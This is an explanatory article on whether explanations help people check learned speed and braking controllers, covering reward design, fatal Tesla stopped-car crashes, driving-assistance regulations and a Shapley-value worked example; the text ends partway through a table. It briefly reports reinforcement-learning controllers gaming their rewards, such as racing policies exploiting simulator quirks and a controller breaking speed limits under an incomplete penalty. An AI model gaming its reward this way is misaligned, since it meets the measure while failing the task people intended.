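# Explaining learned driving controllers: do explanations help people check how a car accelerates and brakes?

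## Learned speed and braking controllers, and what checking them means

Longitudinal control is the control of a vehicle's speed by accelerating and braking. Cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets, and adaptive cruise control also keeps a distance from the car in front. *Car-Following Models* (2023), a review of the field, dates research on adaptive cruise control to the 1970s and the first product to 1995, when Mitsubishi launched a system named Preview Distance Control. Engineers have traditionally written such controllers by hand, often as a short formula. Some vehicles now use a neural network instead, trained on recorded driving or by trial and error. Nobody can work out what the car will do next by reading such a network line by line, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations of it, such as a number for each input or a sentence on the dashboard. These explanations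 can please a passenger without helping anyone find a fault, so it matters what a person is checking and what they are checking it against.

### A controller that an engineer can read

Most adaptive cruise control systems aim for a constant time gap. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) defines the time gap as the time before a collision if the car ahead stopped instantly and the follower kept its speed. Human drivers keep a gap of one to two seconds, and the international standard ISO 15622 recommends 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

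Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, programmed six test cars with a law of this type and ran them on a closed track in China:

$$a = k_g\,(\Delta x - T_g v - G_{\min}) + k_v\,\Delta v$$

Here *a* is the commanded acceleration, Δx the spacing to the car ahead, *v* the car's own speed and Δv how much faster the car ahead is moving. The time gap T_g was 1.5 seconds. The standstill spacing G_min was 9.5 metres, which is large because the team measured from the follower's rear axle to the centre of the car ahead. Both gains, k_g and k_v, were 0.3.

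At 30 km/h, one of the speeds in the experiment, the target spacing is 22 metres. If the real spacing is 20 metres and both cars travel equally fast, the command is 0.3 × (−2), or −0.6 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the car ahead is instead 1 m/s slower, the second term adds another −0.3 m/s². An engineer can then fully explain why the car braked at 0.9 m/s², because two thirds of the braking came from the short gap and one third from the closing speed.

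The formula yields only a request, which the car's drivetrain and brakes turn into motion after a lag. Zheng and colleagues fitted this lag for each of the six cars and got values from 0.46 to 0.93 seconds. A car that brakes late may therefore have a good control law but slow brakes, and no explanation of the law would reveal the slow brakes.

### Replacing the formula with a network

A policy, such as the formula above, is a rule that turns the current situation into an action. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the policy by trial and error, adjusting a network to maximise a numerical reward.

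Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a complete example: a cruise controller meant to damp the stop-and-go waves on a motorway in Tennessee. In their simulator one car replays a recorded real drive, the learning car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the learning car. The network receives the car's own speed, the leader's speed, the gap, and estimates of traffic speed up to a kilometre ahead. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The simulator returns a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Training took about six hours on 90 processors. The reward is

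$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} \;-\; 0.02\,a^2 \;-\; 0.6\,[\text{gap outside allowed range}] \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

where Ē is the average energy use of the 25 vehicles, *h* the gap, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. (The last term applies only when the car is moving and the gap exceeds ten metres.) The designers added the third and fourth terms because a car could otherwise score well on energy and comfort by stopping, or by hanging absurdly far back. The result worked in simulation: with 4% of vehicles under the controller and lane changes allowed, fuel economy rose 15.4% on a recording full of stop-and-go waves.

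That reward does not specify when to brake. The controller learned its braking rule in training, and the rule is spread across four layers of 64 units, with 12,288 weights between those layers alone. The time-gap law, by contrast, has four adjustable numbers, each with a meaning.

A reward is also only as reliable as the simulator used in training. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026), a paper on racing, warns that policies can cut lap times by exploiting quirks of the simulation and no longer drive as a professional would.

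Imitation learning doesn't need a hand-made reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert driver and train the network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. In a second form, they infer the reward the expert seemed to pursue and train the network on that. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, judge cloning adequate for simple driving but weak in complex situations.

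Developers often combine the two methods. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) examines ReCogDrive, a published driving policy trained by imitation and then fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised its simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. On a full-scale car, the fine-tuned version got further into a left-hand curve in all six paired runs, by 10.4 metres on average, though six pairs were too few to establish the size of the gain. The version with the higher simulator score therefore also did better on the road, but humans still had to intervene with both versions, and the score doesn't show why.

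### Where the policy sits in the car

In a modular design, perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, a motion planner chooses the path and speed, and low-level control operates the pedals and steering. An end-to-end design uses one network to turn sensor data into commands. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that engineers can trace faults more easily through separate modules, but errors in early modules accumulate in later ones.

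A learned policy can perform just one step in this chain. The wave-smoothing network takes as input a gap and speeds that other equipment has already measured. What its output controls can also vary from car to car. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes an open-road trial of 100 speed-controlled cars in which the control software sent some cars a torque or acceleration request. In others, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), it could only change the set point of the factory cruise control, which then braked by its own rules.

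Hand-written backup rules complicate the matter further. Lichtlé and colleagues added two fixed rules that override their network. If the estimated time to collision falls to six seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s². If the gap grows beyond 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The collision estimate deliberately exaggerates the car's own speed, so when both cars travel at 30 m/s, the first rule takes over at a gap of 30 metres and the second at 180 metres. The network controls the car only between those distances. If the car brakes at a gap of 28 metres under these conditions, the first rule is responsible, and an explanation computed from the network would account for an output the car did not use.

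Commercial systems have a similar structure on a larger scale. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end AI stack with a separate safety-certified stack for perception and planning. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, each stack proposes a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one in real time. Anyone explaining a stop in such a car first has to establish which stack caused it. Some developers don't use learning at all. Popa (2026), in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*, reports that the Belgian company Aidoptation is testing at 120 km/h on motorways with deterministic models and no AI.

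### Expected behaviour, written so that it can fail

Expected behaviour has to be stated specifically enough that a particular decision could violate it. "Drives sensibly" is too vague to test, because no recording could show it to be false. Traffic researchers have a standard set of testable statements, the rational driving constraints, which *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) traces to work from 2011. Each constraint concerns a slope, specifically whether acceleration rises or falls when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

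| Statement | In symbols | Time-gap law above |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller gap never means less braking | ∂a/∂(gap) ≥ 0 | 0.3, holds everywhere |
| More speed never means more acceleration | ∂a/∂v ≤ 0 | −0.45, holds everywhere |
| A car ahead that pulls away faster never means more braking | ∂a/∂(Δv) ≥ 0 | 0.3, holds everywhere |
| No braking without a cause | a ≥ 0 if the gap is long enough and the car ahead is no slower | Holds: neither term can be negative |

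For a car above the speed limit, the second line becomes "speeding never means more acceleration". An engineer can check whether the formula satisfies all four lines in every possible situation with a minute of algebra. Checking a network means computing its slopes at one situation after another, and the engineer can never try them all.

*RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) tested networks trained to copy the recorded behaviour of a commercial adaptive cruise control. At the shortest gap setting, a plain network predicted the car's acceleration with a typical error of 0.209 m/s², almost the same as a fitted formula (0.208), but it broke the gap rule at about 60% of the test moments. At the longest gap setting, its predictions again matched the recordings well, but it crashed when driving a simulated car. Another network, penalised during training for every wrong slope, broke no rule and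 did not crash.

The results show that a low prediction error on recorded data can conceal bad driving. The evidence linking broken rules to crashes is weaker. Another of their networks also broke rules about half the time at the short setting, yet it finished the long-gap run that the plain network failed. Their count also treats a slope barely on the wrong side of zero the same as a steep one. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) likewise states that obeying the slope rules is enough to guarantee that a car settles back to a steady gap after a small disturbance, but that a car can also settle without obeying them. A broken rule is therefore a reason to look closer, though some are legitimate, such as when a car speeds up towards a lorry because it is about to overtake.

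The fourth statement is the hardest to define, because someone has to list what counts as a cause for braking. Phantom braking, which is braking with no hazard present, has caused incidents on public roads. But the wave-smoothing controller may slow for a jam a kilometre away that the driver cannot see. The driver would consider this braking without cause, even though engineers designed the controller to do it.

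### Why people want explanations, and two ways to supply them

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, list four usual reasons for wanting an interpretable model: to create trust in it, to check that it works as expected, to improve it by comparing it with expert domain knowledge, and to learn from it. Checking and comparing both require someone to have formed expectations beforehand. A user can come to trust a model without such expectations and without looking at any of its decisions.

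One way to explain a policy is to make it readable by design, as a formula, a set of rules or a decision tree. Another is to use a separate, post hoc method to explain a model that is already trained. SHAP is a post hoc method that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Liessner and colleagues prefer post hoc methods because most readable policies give up the neural networks that made reinforcement learning powerful.

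A surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model that engineers train to copy an opaque policy, falls between the two. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate. A surrogate is worth reading only where it copies well, and that can vary widely. Li and colleagues fitted a formula with the same form as the time-gap law to a real car's behaviour. Its typical spacing error was 1.5 metres at the shortest gap setting and 22.8 metres at the longest, though the formula was equally easy to read in both cases.

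An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the decision, and plausible if a person finds it sensible. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the wave-smoothing car slows because of the jam a kilometre ahead, just as the gap in front is shrinking. The explanation "Braking, vehicle ahead is close" would seem sensible to nearly everyone on board, but it would be false. An engineer can test it by giving the network the same situation with a wider gap. If the command does not change, the gap was not the cause.

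A faithful explanation can also be wildly implausible, which is when it is most useful. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. They suggest that a dashboard message giving 85 mph as the reason could have prompted a passenger or backup driver to step in. They did not test the message on anyone, but a person who can see the road could tell that an 85 mph limit is absurd and that the car had made a mistake.

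### Who needs explanations, and what counts as help

An engineer checking a controller has hours and can rerun a decision with altered inputs, while a safety driver, the trained person who supervises a test vehicle, has only seconds. An ordinary driver has the same pedals and just as little time, but lacks the training, and a passenger may have only a stop button. Investigators arrive after the event and depend on what the car stored. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the case of an empty car that hits a girl with no witness present, and argue that only an accurate log of actions and their explanations could show what went wrong. A log of plausible but unfaithful reasons would be worse than none, because it would lead investigators to examine the wrong part.

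Trust alone does not count as help for any of these people. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a study in which explanations on a windscreen display raised passengers' trust and their sense of safety. Passengers could feel both in a car with defective brakes. Four outcomes do count:

- Faults found: how many real or planted faults (defects that experimenters put in on purpose) people detect with the explanation, compared with people who lack it.
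- False alarms: how often people call a sound controller faulty. Somebody who condemns every controller will find every fault, so the first figure means little without this one.
- Correct prediction: whether people can tell, before seeing it, what the car will do in a new situation. This tests their mental model, meaning their working beliefs about how the car decides.
- Timely intervention: whether people brake or take over when they need to, early enough, and leave the car alone otherwise. Speed by itself is a poor measure here. In an experiment that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite, drivers with four seconds' warning reacted faster than drivers with seven, and took over worse.

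## Unexplained stops on public roads and what regulators ask for

In October 2025 two Tesla drivers died in nearly identical crashes, 25 days apart. Each was in a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane at night when another vehicle hit it from behind. The possible role of driver assistance became public only at the end of August 2026, when reporters at Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, matched both crashes with reports that Tesla had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Nobody has publicly established why either car stopped.

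### Two cars at 0 mph

The first crash happened at about 9.25 pm on 6 October, on Interstate 4 in Florida. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, a lorry driver tried to avoid the Tesla in the centre lane, clipped its rear, hit a guardrail and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry and killed the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported at the time that the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. In the second crash, just after 3 am on 31 October, a Ford F-350 pickup hit another stopped Tesla on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, found no local report that mentioned driver assistance.

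Tesla had to report both crashes under a 2021 NHTSA order. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that the order applies when a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash injured or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it throughout.

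In both filings, Tesla listed the engagement status as "Verified Engaged", the car's movement before the crash as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph. For the Mesa crash, it also reported clear weather, no unusual road conditions and contact across the whole rear of the car. Tesla said it has data from each car's event data recorder, which stores the last seconds before an impact, and telematics data, which the car sends to the company.

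Tesla redacted three fields as confidential business information: the crash narrative, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Lambert counts redacted narratives in 99.9% of Tesla's reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. Tesla also accounts for about 85% of all reports under the order, nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert believes Tesla's cars drive the most assisted miles, so that share alone does not show that its system is worse than its rivals'.

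The reporters inferred the match between filings and crashes, though the inference is strong. In the Florida case, the filing's timestamp, converted to local time, is within minutes of the time police gave, and the road, car model and fatal outcome also match. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Without the software version, the public can't tell whether the cars were running Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD). Recent versions of FSD drive with an end-to-end network, while Autopilot is older software with more hand-written code, so a learned controller may not have been driving. The open fields also don't show when either car began to slow, or who or what slowed it.

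Electrek names two possible causes, phantom braking and a medical emergency in which the system holds the car in place. Tesla has already faced an NHTSA investigation and a class action over phantom braking. At least two other causes are possible, and European rules for driver assistance show how a system could make such stops by design. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a car whose driver looks away and ignores the warnings must begin bringing itself to a safe stop after 18 seconds at the latest. If the separate emergency braking system halts the car, the assistance may not pull away again until the driver does something, so a false alarm could leave the car standing for as long as the driver fails to react. The regulation did not govern these two American cars, but either kind of stop would look the same in Tesla's public filings as a stop caused by a faulty policy.

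### Eleven drivers in France

A French case shows that phantom braking does not require a learned controller. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint, saying their cars stopped suddenly and without warning. One described a stop from 100 km/h on a motorway. The Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults.

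These cars have automatic emergency braking, which brakes hard only when it predicts a collision. An engineer can write the trigger by hand, for instance as a threshold on the time to collision. But a neural network may still recognise the objects that feed the trigger, and if it mistakes a shadow for a lorry, even a readable rule will stop the car. The explanation "time to collision fell below the threshold" would be faithful to the rule, but the investigator would still have to look elsewhere for the fault. The complaint is good evidence that drivers experience unexplained braking, but it isn't evidence for or against learned speed control until someone finds out what triggered the stops.

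### What a full log would settle

If an investigator of the Florida crash had a complete log of speed, pedal positions and detected objects, the speed trace alone would rule out some causes. From 65 mph (29 m/s), an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes under four seconds, while a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes about fifteen. A hard stop would point towards emergency braking or a phantom hazard, and a gentle one towards a planned stop or a driver easing off. The event data recorder might not show how the car stopped, since it would hold only zeros if the car had already been stationary for a while, but the telematics could cover an earlier period.

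Pedal data can show whether a person intervened. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes a Model 3 that left a quiet street and killed a woman inside her house. A Tesla vice president, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the car had been travelling at 73 mph and that the driver had manually overridden the system. If the log confirms this, we can answer the most important question about the crash without explaining a network. But Tesla chose to publish those two details, and it has withheld the equivalent details about Florida and Mesa.

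The list of detected objects is harder to interpret. In a modular car, the planner acts on that list. If the log lists a vehicle 30 metres ahead and the video shows an empty road, perception failed. If the log lists no object and the car braked anyway, the investigator should look at the planner or whatever else can command the brakes. An end-to-end network may also produce a list of objects, for the dashboard display or as a training aid, while its braking command depends on other features of the image. An investigator could then mistake a "vehicle ahead" entry at the moment of braking for the cause.

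To find the cause, someone has to rerun the same network on the recorded camera images with altered inputs. Engineers with that access have diagnosed phantom braking in a test car. An outside investigator would need the log, the raw images and the exact software version. The version matters because a retrained network may behave differently in the same scene, but it is one of the three fields that Tesla redacts.

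Japan raised three concerns about end-to-end systems in an October 2026 paper: their decisions are hard to see into, those decisions are hard to reproduce, and root causes are hard to find after accidents. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues United Nations papers on vehicle rules, summarises the paper.

Even a perfect explanation of why the software failed to brake would leave out the drivers' condition and behavior. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates US transport accidents, examined two crashes in which Fords with partial automation hit stationary vehicles. In one crash, in Philadelphia, it found that the Ford's driver was impaired, probably distracted by a phone, and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. In the other crash, the driver of the stationary vehicle was impaired by alcohol.

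### The rules for driver assistance

Regulators can ask a manufacturer to explain its driving policy or to produce evidence of how the car behaves. The rules in place or on the way at the end of 2026 mostly require evidence of behaviour.

| Rule or standard | Status, December 2026 | Explanation of the policy | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | In force since September 2024, since amended | Yes: a general description, for the approval authority | Track and road tests, an audit, crash reports |
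| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving) | Due in force in early 2027 unless too many countries object | Mainly an argument that the system is safe | Safety case, tests, monitoring in service |
| NHTSA crash reporting order | In force since 2021 | No, though reports include a crash narrative | Data on each crash |
| NHTSA braking tests for automated vehicles | Planned | No | Measured braking |
| ISO 26262 | Industry standard | No specific demand | Proof that faults in electronics and software stay safe |
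| ISO 21448 | Industry standard | No specific demand | Proof that a fault-free system copes with situations it might misread |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Industry specification | No general demand; explanations can serve as evidence | Safety argument covering data, training and tests |

Regulation 171 comes closest to requiring an explanation. It covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible, including FSD as sold in Europe. The manufacturer must give the approval authority "a simple explanation of all the functions", including control strategies. It must also list every input with its working range and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour.

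For the time-gap law of the first section, an engineer could meet that last demand in four lines, stating for example that one metre less gap means 0.3 m/s² more braking. The same statement about a network would be true in some situations and false in others, because the effect of the gap depends on all the other inputs, so the manufacturer can accurately describe only a tendency. The authority then has to judge whether the explanation of the chosen strategy is "understandable" and "logical", which is a test of plausibility. It must also check accuracy by testing a number of the declared functions, and the results must correspond with the description. But it normally follows the manufacturer's own test procedures, and a description can fit every tested situation even if the network's output depends on something else.

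Drivers receive less information. The car must tell them its status, what manoeuvres it is performing and what limits it has reached, and its messages must encourage them to understand what the system intends to do. The regulation does not require the car to explain why it brakes in a particular case.

The rule on unnecessary braking is that a system "shall aim to" avoid disrupting the flow of traffic. The text defines "shall aim to" as a requirement that a system may not always achieve. If the system fails to achieve it during assessment, the manufacturer has to show why, and why the system is still free from unreasonable risk. Deceleration must also stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless safety requires harder braking.

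After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any crash it learns of that caused an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on or had been on in the previous five seconds. It must then investigate whether the system contributed to the crash. The American order uses a 30-second window, so it would cover a crash ten seconds after the system switched off, while the European duty would not. The manufacturer must also report yearly totals, including distance driven, crashes, stops for unresponsive drivers and occasions when the system switched itself off. The required totals don't include braking without a hazard, so the yearly figures need not show such braking unless it involves a crash.

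The public sees little of this material. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority approved FSD Supervised under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Dutch officials may therefore have read an account of the control strategy that the Florida police and European buyers cannot see.

The systems covered are also becoming more capable. A UN working group has sent further amendments to a vote. They would extend the provisions for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the car starts itself. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway objected that the amendments may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, where the driver no longer has to supervise.

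### The rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, covers vehicles that perform the whole driving task. UN delegates approved it in June 2026, but it is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the text counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

Its core is a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) says the safety case replaces fixed test procedures and is reviewed by the approval authority. Japan's delegate, presenting the draft in March, explained that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes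 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance for this scheme, under which a manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the careful-driver standard. A manufacturer could explain this in full without knowing why its network brakes the car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set separate EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which likewise combine tests with documentation that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

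In the United States, NHTSA's crash order collects behavioural data, but how informative the data are depends on which fields companies leave open. In June 2026 the agency also ended the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles with automated driving systems. Chemello (2026), in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, reports that the agency will set new procedures to test whether such vehicles brake safely. A conventional brake test needs a foot on a pedal, so testers will need another way to command a stop. Such a test can show that a car stops within the required distance when it should, but it would not reveal phantom braking, in which a car brakes unnecessarily. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing and data recording, and is taking comments until July 2027.

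Two industry standards cover different causes of a bad stop. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken radar detecting a wall that isn't there. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are inadequate for the situation, such as a working camera and network that mistake a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to analyse both kinds of hazard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI components and calls for a safety argument that covers the training data. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further, with an audited management system for AI that would regulate how companies develop and update their models. The proposal's stated advantages include avoiding both AI-specific test procedures for each product and a new approval for every model update.

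### Is evidence about behaviour enough?

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, makes the fullest case for explanation in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). It recommends that AI systems be able to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that known risks do not come back. It also notes that scenario tests work well for common situations but less well for rare ones, and that a manufacturer can tune its car to a published list of scenarios. The Forum also wants randomised tests and mandatory incident reporting, so it doesn't offer explanation as a replacement for behavioural evidence.

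However, a regulator can hold a car to the same standard whether its policy is a formula or a network. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the UN vote and praised the rules' technology-neutral approach and uniform performance requirements. Examiners license human drivers in much the same way, by watching them drive. Regulators also have good reason to distrust explanations as grounds for approval, because an official who reads a sensible but unfaithful account of a controller may test the controller less thoroughly.

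How far testing can go depends on how rare the fault is. If unwarranted stops occur at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is

$$P(\text{no stop}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

If a car makes unexplained stops at an average rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres falls to 5% when λn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes such a stop less than once in ten million kilometres, a manufacturer therefore needs thirty million kilometres without one. One test car driving day and night at 100 km/h would take 34 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each covering 50 assisted kilometres a day, would take six days. Retraining complicates this calculation because a retrained model counts as a new version that needs validating again, according to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

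Monitoring cars in service can therefore show what a test track cannot, provided that it counts the right events. The European Commission tested two simple indicators on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators are useful for detecting a car that follows too closely, but a Tesla stopped in an empty lane would look safe on both, even with a lorry approaching from behind, because it has plenty of space in front.

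Backup systems also offer little protection against unnecessary stops. Regulation 171 requires emergency braking in every car it covers and forbids the assistance system from suppressing it, which helps protect against a policy that brakes too little. But emergency braking cannot undo a stop, and a cap on deceleration strict enough to prevent phantom braking would also weaken the car's response to a real child in the road. The remaining backup is the driver, who can override the system by pressing the accelerator but must be awake and paying attention to do so.

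Behavioural evidence can provide much of what regulators need to approve a type of car, without any account of the network, if they start counting unnecessary braking. Accountability for a single crash requires more, because a family or a court cannot learn from a low fleet-wide rate why one car stopped on Interstate 4. Finding out takes the log, the camera images and a rerun of the exact software with altered inputs. A regulator could require manufacturers to preserve the log, images and software and to do the rerun under supervision. This would test a suspected cause directly without obliging anyone to publish the network. Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems may lead to such a requirement, but its first step is to identify the issues.

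## A simulated speed controller explained input by input

An investigator who reruns a driving network with altered inputs gets a list of outputs but still has to work out from them why the car braked. Shapley values, which come from game theory, turn such reruns into one number per input. Liessner and colleagues used them to explain a learned speed controller in a simulator. The controller has only seven inputs and one output, so a reader can follow the explanation by hand and judge how much it would help an engineer looking for a fault.

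### The driving task and its penalties

Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues describe the simulator in *LongiControl*. They designed it so that a controller could be trained fairly quickly on an ordinary laptop. An electric car drives along a single-lane road with randomly placed speed limits between 20 and 100 km/h. The limits are at least 100 metres apart, and neighbouring limits differ by at most 40 km/h. The designers treat slower traffic as another speed limit, so the controller has no input for the gap to a car in front.

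Ten times a second, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, where positive values press the accelerator and negative values press the brake. At zero the car coasts and gradually slows, so holding a steady speed takes a slightly positive output. The seven inputs are the car's speed, its acceleration one step earlier, the current speed limit, the next two limits, and the distances to those two. The car receives information about limits up to 150 metres ahead.

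Liessner and colleagues trained the controller to keep a weighted sum of four penalties low:

$$r = -\left(1.0\,\frac{|v - v_{\lim}|}{v_{\lim}} + 0.5\,\hat{E} + 1.0\,\frac{|a - a_{\text{prev}}|}{\Delta t} + 1.0\,[v > v_{\lim}]\right)$$

The first term is meant to penalise slow driving, and the second penalises energy use. The third penalises jerk, a change in acceleration that passengers feel as a jolt. The last term adds a fixed penalty of 1 whenever the car is speeding.

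The first term keeps the car from saving energy by standing still, as one term in the wave-smoothing reward also does. The designers needed the last term because the first penalizes driving 5 km/h too fast as much as driving 5 km/h too slow. At a limit of 50 km/h, the penalty for either error is 0.1 per step. With the speeding term, the penalty is 1.1 at 55 km/h and still 0.1 at 45 km/h. When Dohmen and colleagues trained a controller with the first penalty alone, it broke the speed limits.

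The training algorithm in the Shapley study, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), uses two networks. One of them, the actor, is the policy: it turns the seven inputs into a pedal command. The other, the critic, learns to predict the total future reward if the car takes a given action in a given situation. After a step from situation *s* to situation *s′* that earned a reward *R*, the algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the error

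$$\big(R + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')) - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where Q is the critic's prediction and π(s′) is the actor's command in the new situation. It then adjusts the actor in whichever direction raises the critic's prediction. The factor γ, here 0.995, makes later rewards count for less. At ten steps a second, a reward 14 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. A car doing 80 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time, twice the distance over which it knows the speed limits.

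After training, only the actor drives. Even for a task this simple, it has two layers of 256 units and about 67,600 weights.

### Dividing a command among its inputs

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a controller, they divide the difference between the actual command and a typical one among the inputs.

Let f(S) be the command when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the others are unknown, which in practice means averaging over reference values for them. With every input unknown, the result is the base rate, f(∅). Now reveal the inputs one after another, and credit each with the change in the command when its turn comes. The credit can depend on the order, so the method averages it over every possible order. With *d* inputs there are d! orders, so the Shapley value of input *j* is

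$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{o}\Big[f\big(B_o \text{ and } j\big) - f\big(B_o\big)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over every order *o*, and B_o is the set of inputs revealed before *j* in that order. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), which presents a software library for reinforcement learning, applies an equivalent formula to the predicted value of an action, the quantity a critic estimates. Liessner and colleagues apply it to the actor. The actor is the better choice for explaining what a car did, because only its output moves the pedals.

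In any single order, the credits are successive steps from the base rate to the actual command, so they add up to the difference between the two. Their averages must do the same. This property is called additivity:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j$$

where φ₀ is the base rate. A hand-written law with two inputs makes a simple example:

$$\text{command} = 0.1 \times (\text{gap} - 30) + 0.5 \times \text{relative speed}$$

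The command is in m/s², the gap is in metres, and the relative speed is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own. Suppose the average gap is 30 metres and the average relative speed is 0, so that the base rate is 0. The gap is now 20 metres, and the car ahead is 4 m/s slower. Revealing the gap first takes the command from 0 to −1.0, and revealing the relative speed then takes it to −3.0. In the other order, the command goes from 0 to −2.0 and then to −3.0. Either way, the gap contributes −1.0 and the relative speed −2.0, so one third of the braking is due to the short gap and two thirds to the car closing in on the one ahead.

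The order makes no difference here because the law adds its two terms, but a network can combine inputs in other ways. A controller might, for example, brake at 3 m/s² only if the gap is under 25 metres and the car ahead is more than 2 m/s slower, and otherwise do nothing. In the same situation, whichever input we reveal second gets the full −3.0, and the first gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input −1.5. An engineer could easily take this to mean that the short gap alone would have caused half the braking, when it would have caused none. Rerunning the controller once with the relative speed set to zero would show this.

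Seven inputs form 128 sets, and every further input doubles that number, so researchers usually approximate. Liessner and colleagues used a method that Saulières classifies as DeepSHAP. *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation* (2025) explains that DeepSHAP replaces the non-linear parts of the network with linear approximations, then passes contributions back from the output through every neuron to the inputs. DeepSHAP compares the situation with a set of background samples. The Dresden study used the states recorded on the test drive itself as the background, and another background would give different contributions. Because the method is approximate, the contributions add up only roughly to the command. With just seven inputs, an engineer could check them against the exact values, which would be impossible for the thousands of pixels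 in a camera image.

### One decision at 270 metres

Liessner and colleagues let the trained controller drive a new route and recorded every input and command. They then picked one moment, 270 metres from the start and about 20 metres after the speed limit had risen.

| Input | Value | Contribution to the command |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | +0.08 |
| Own speed | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) | −0.78 |
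| Previous acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | +0.09 |
| Current speed limit | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) | +1.45 |
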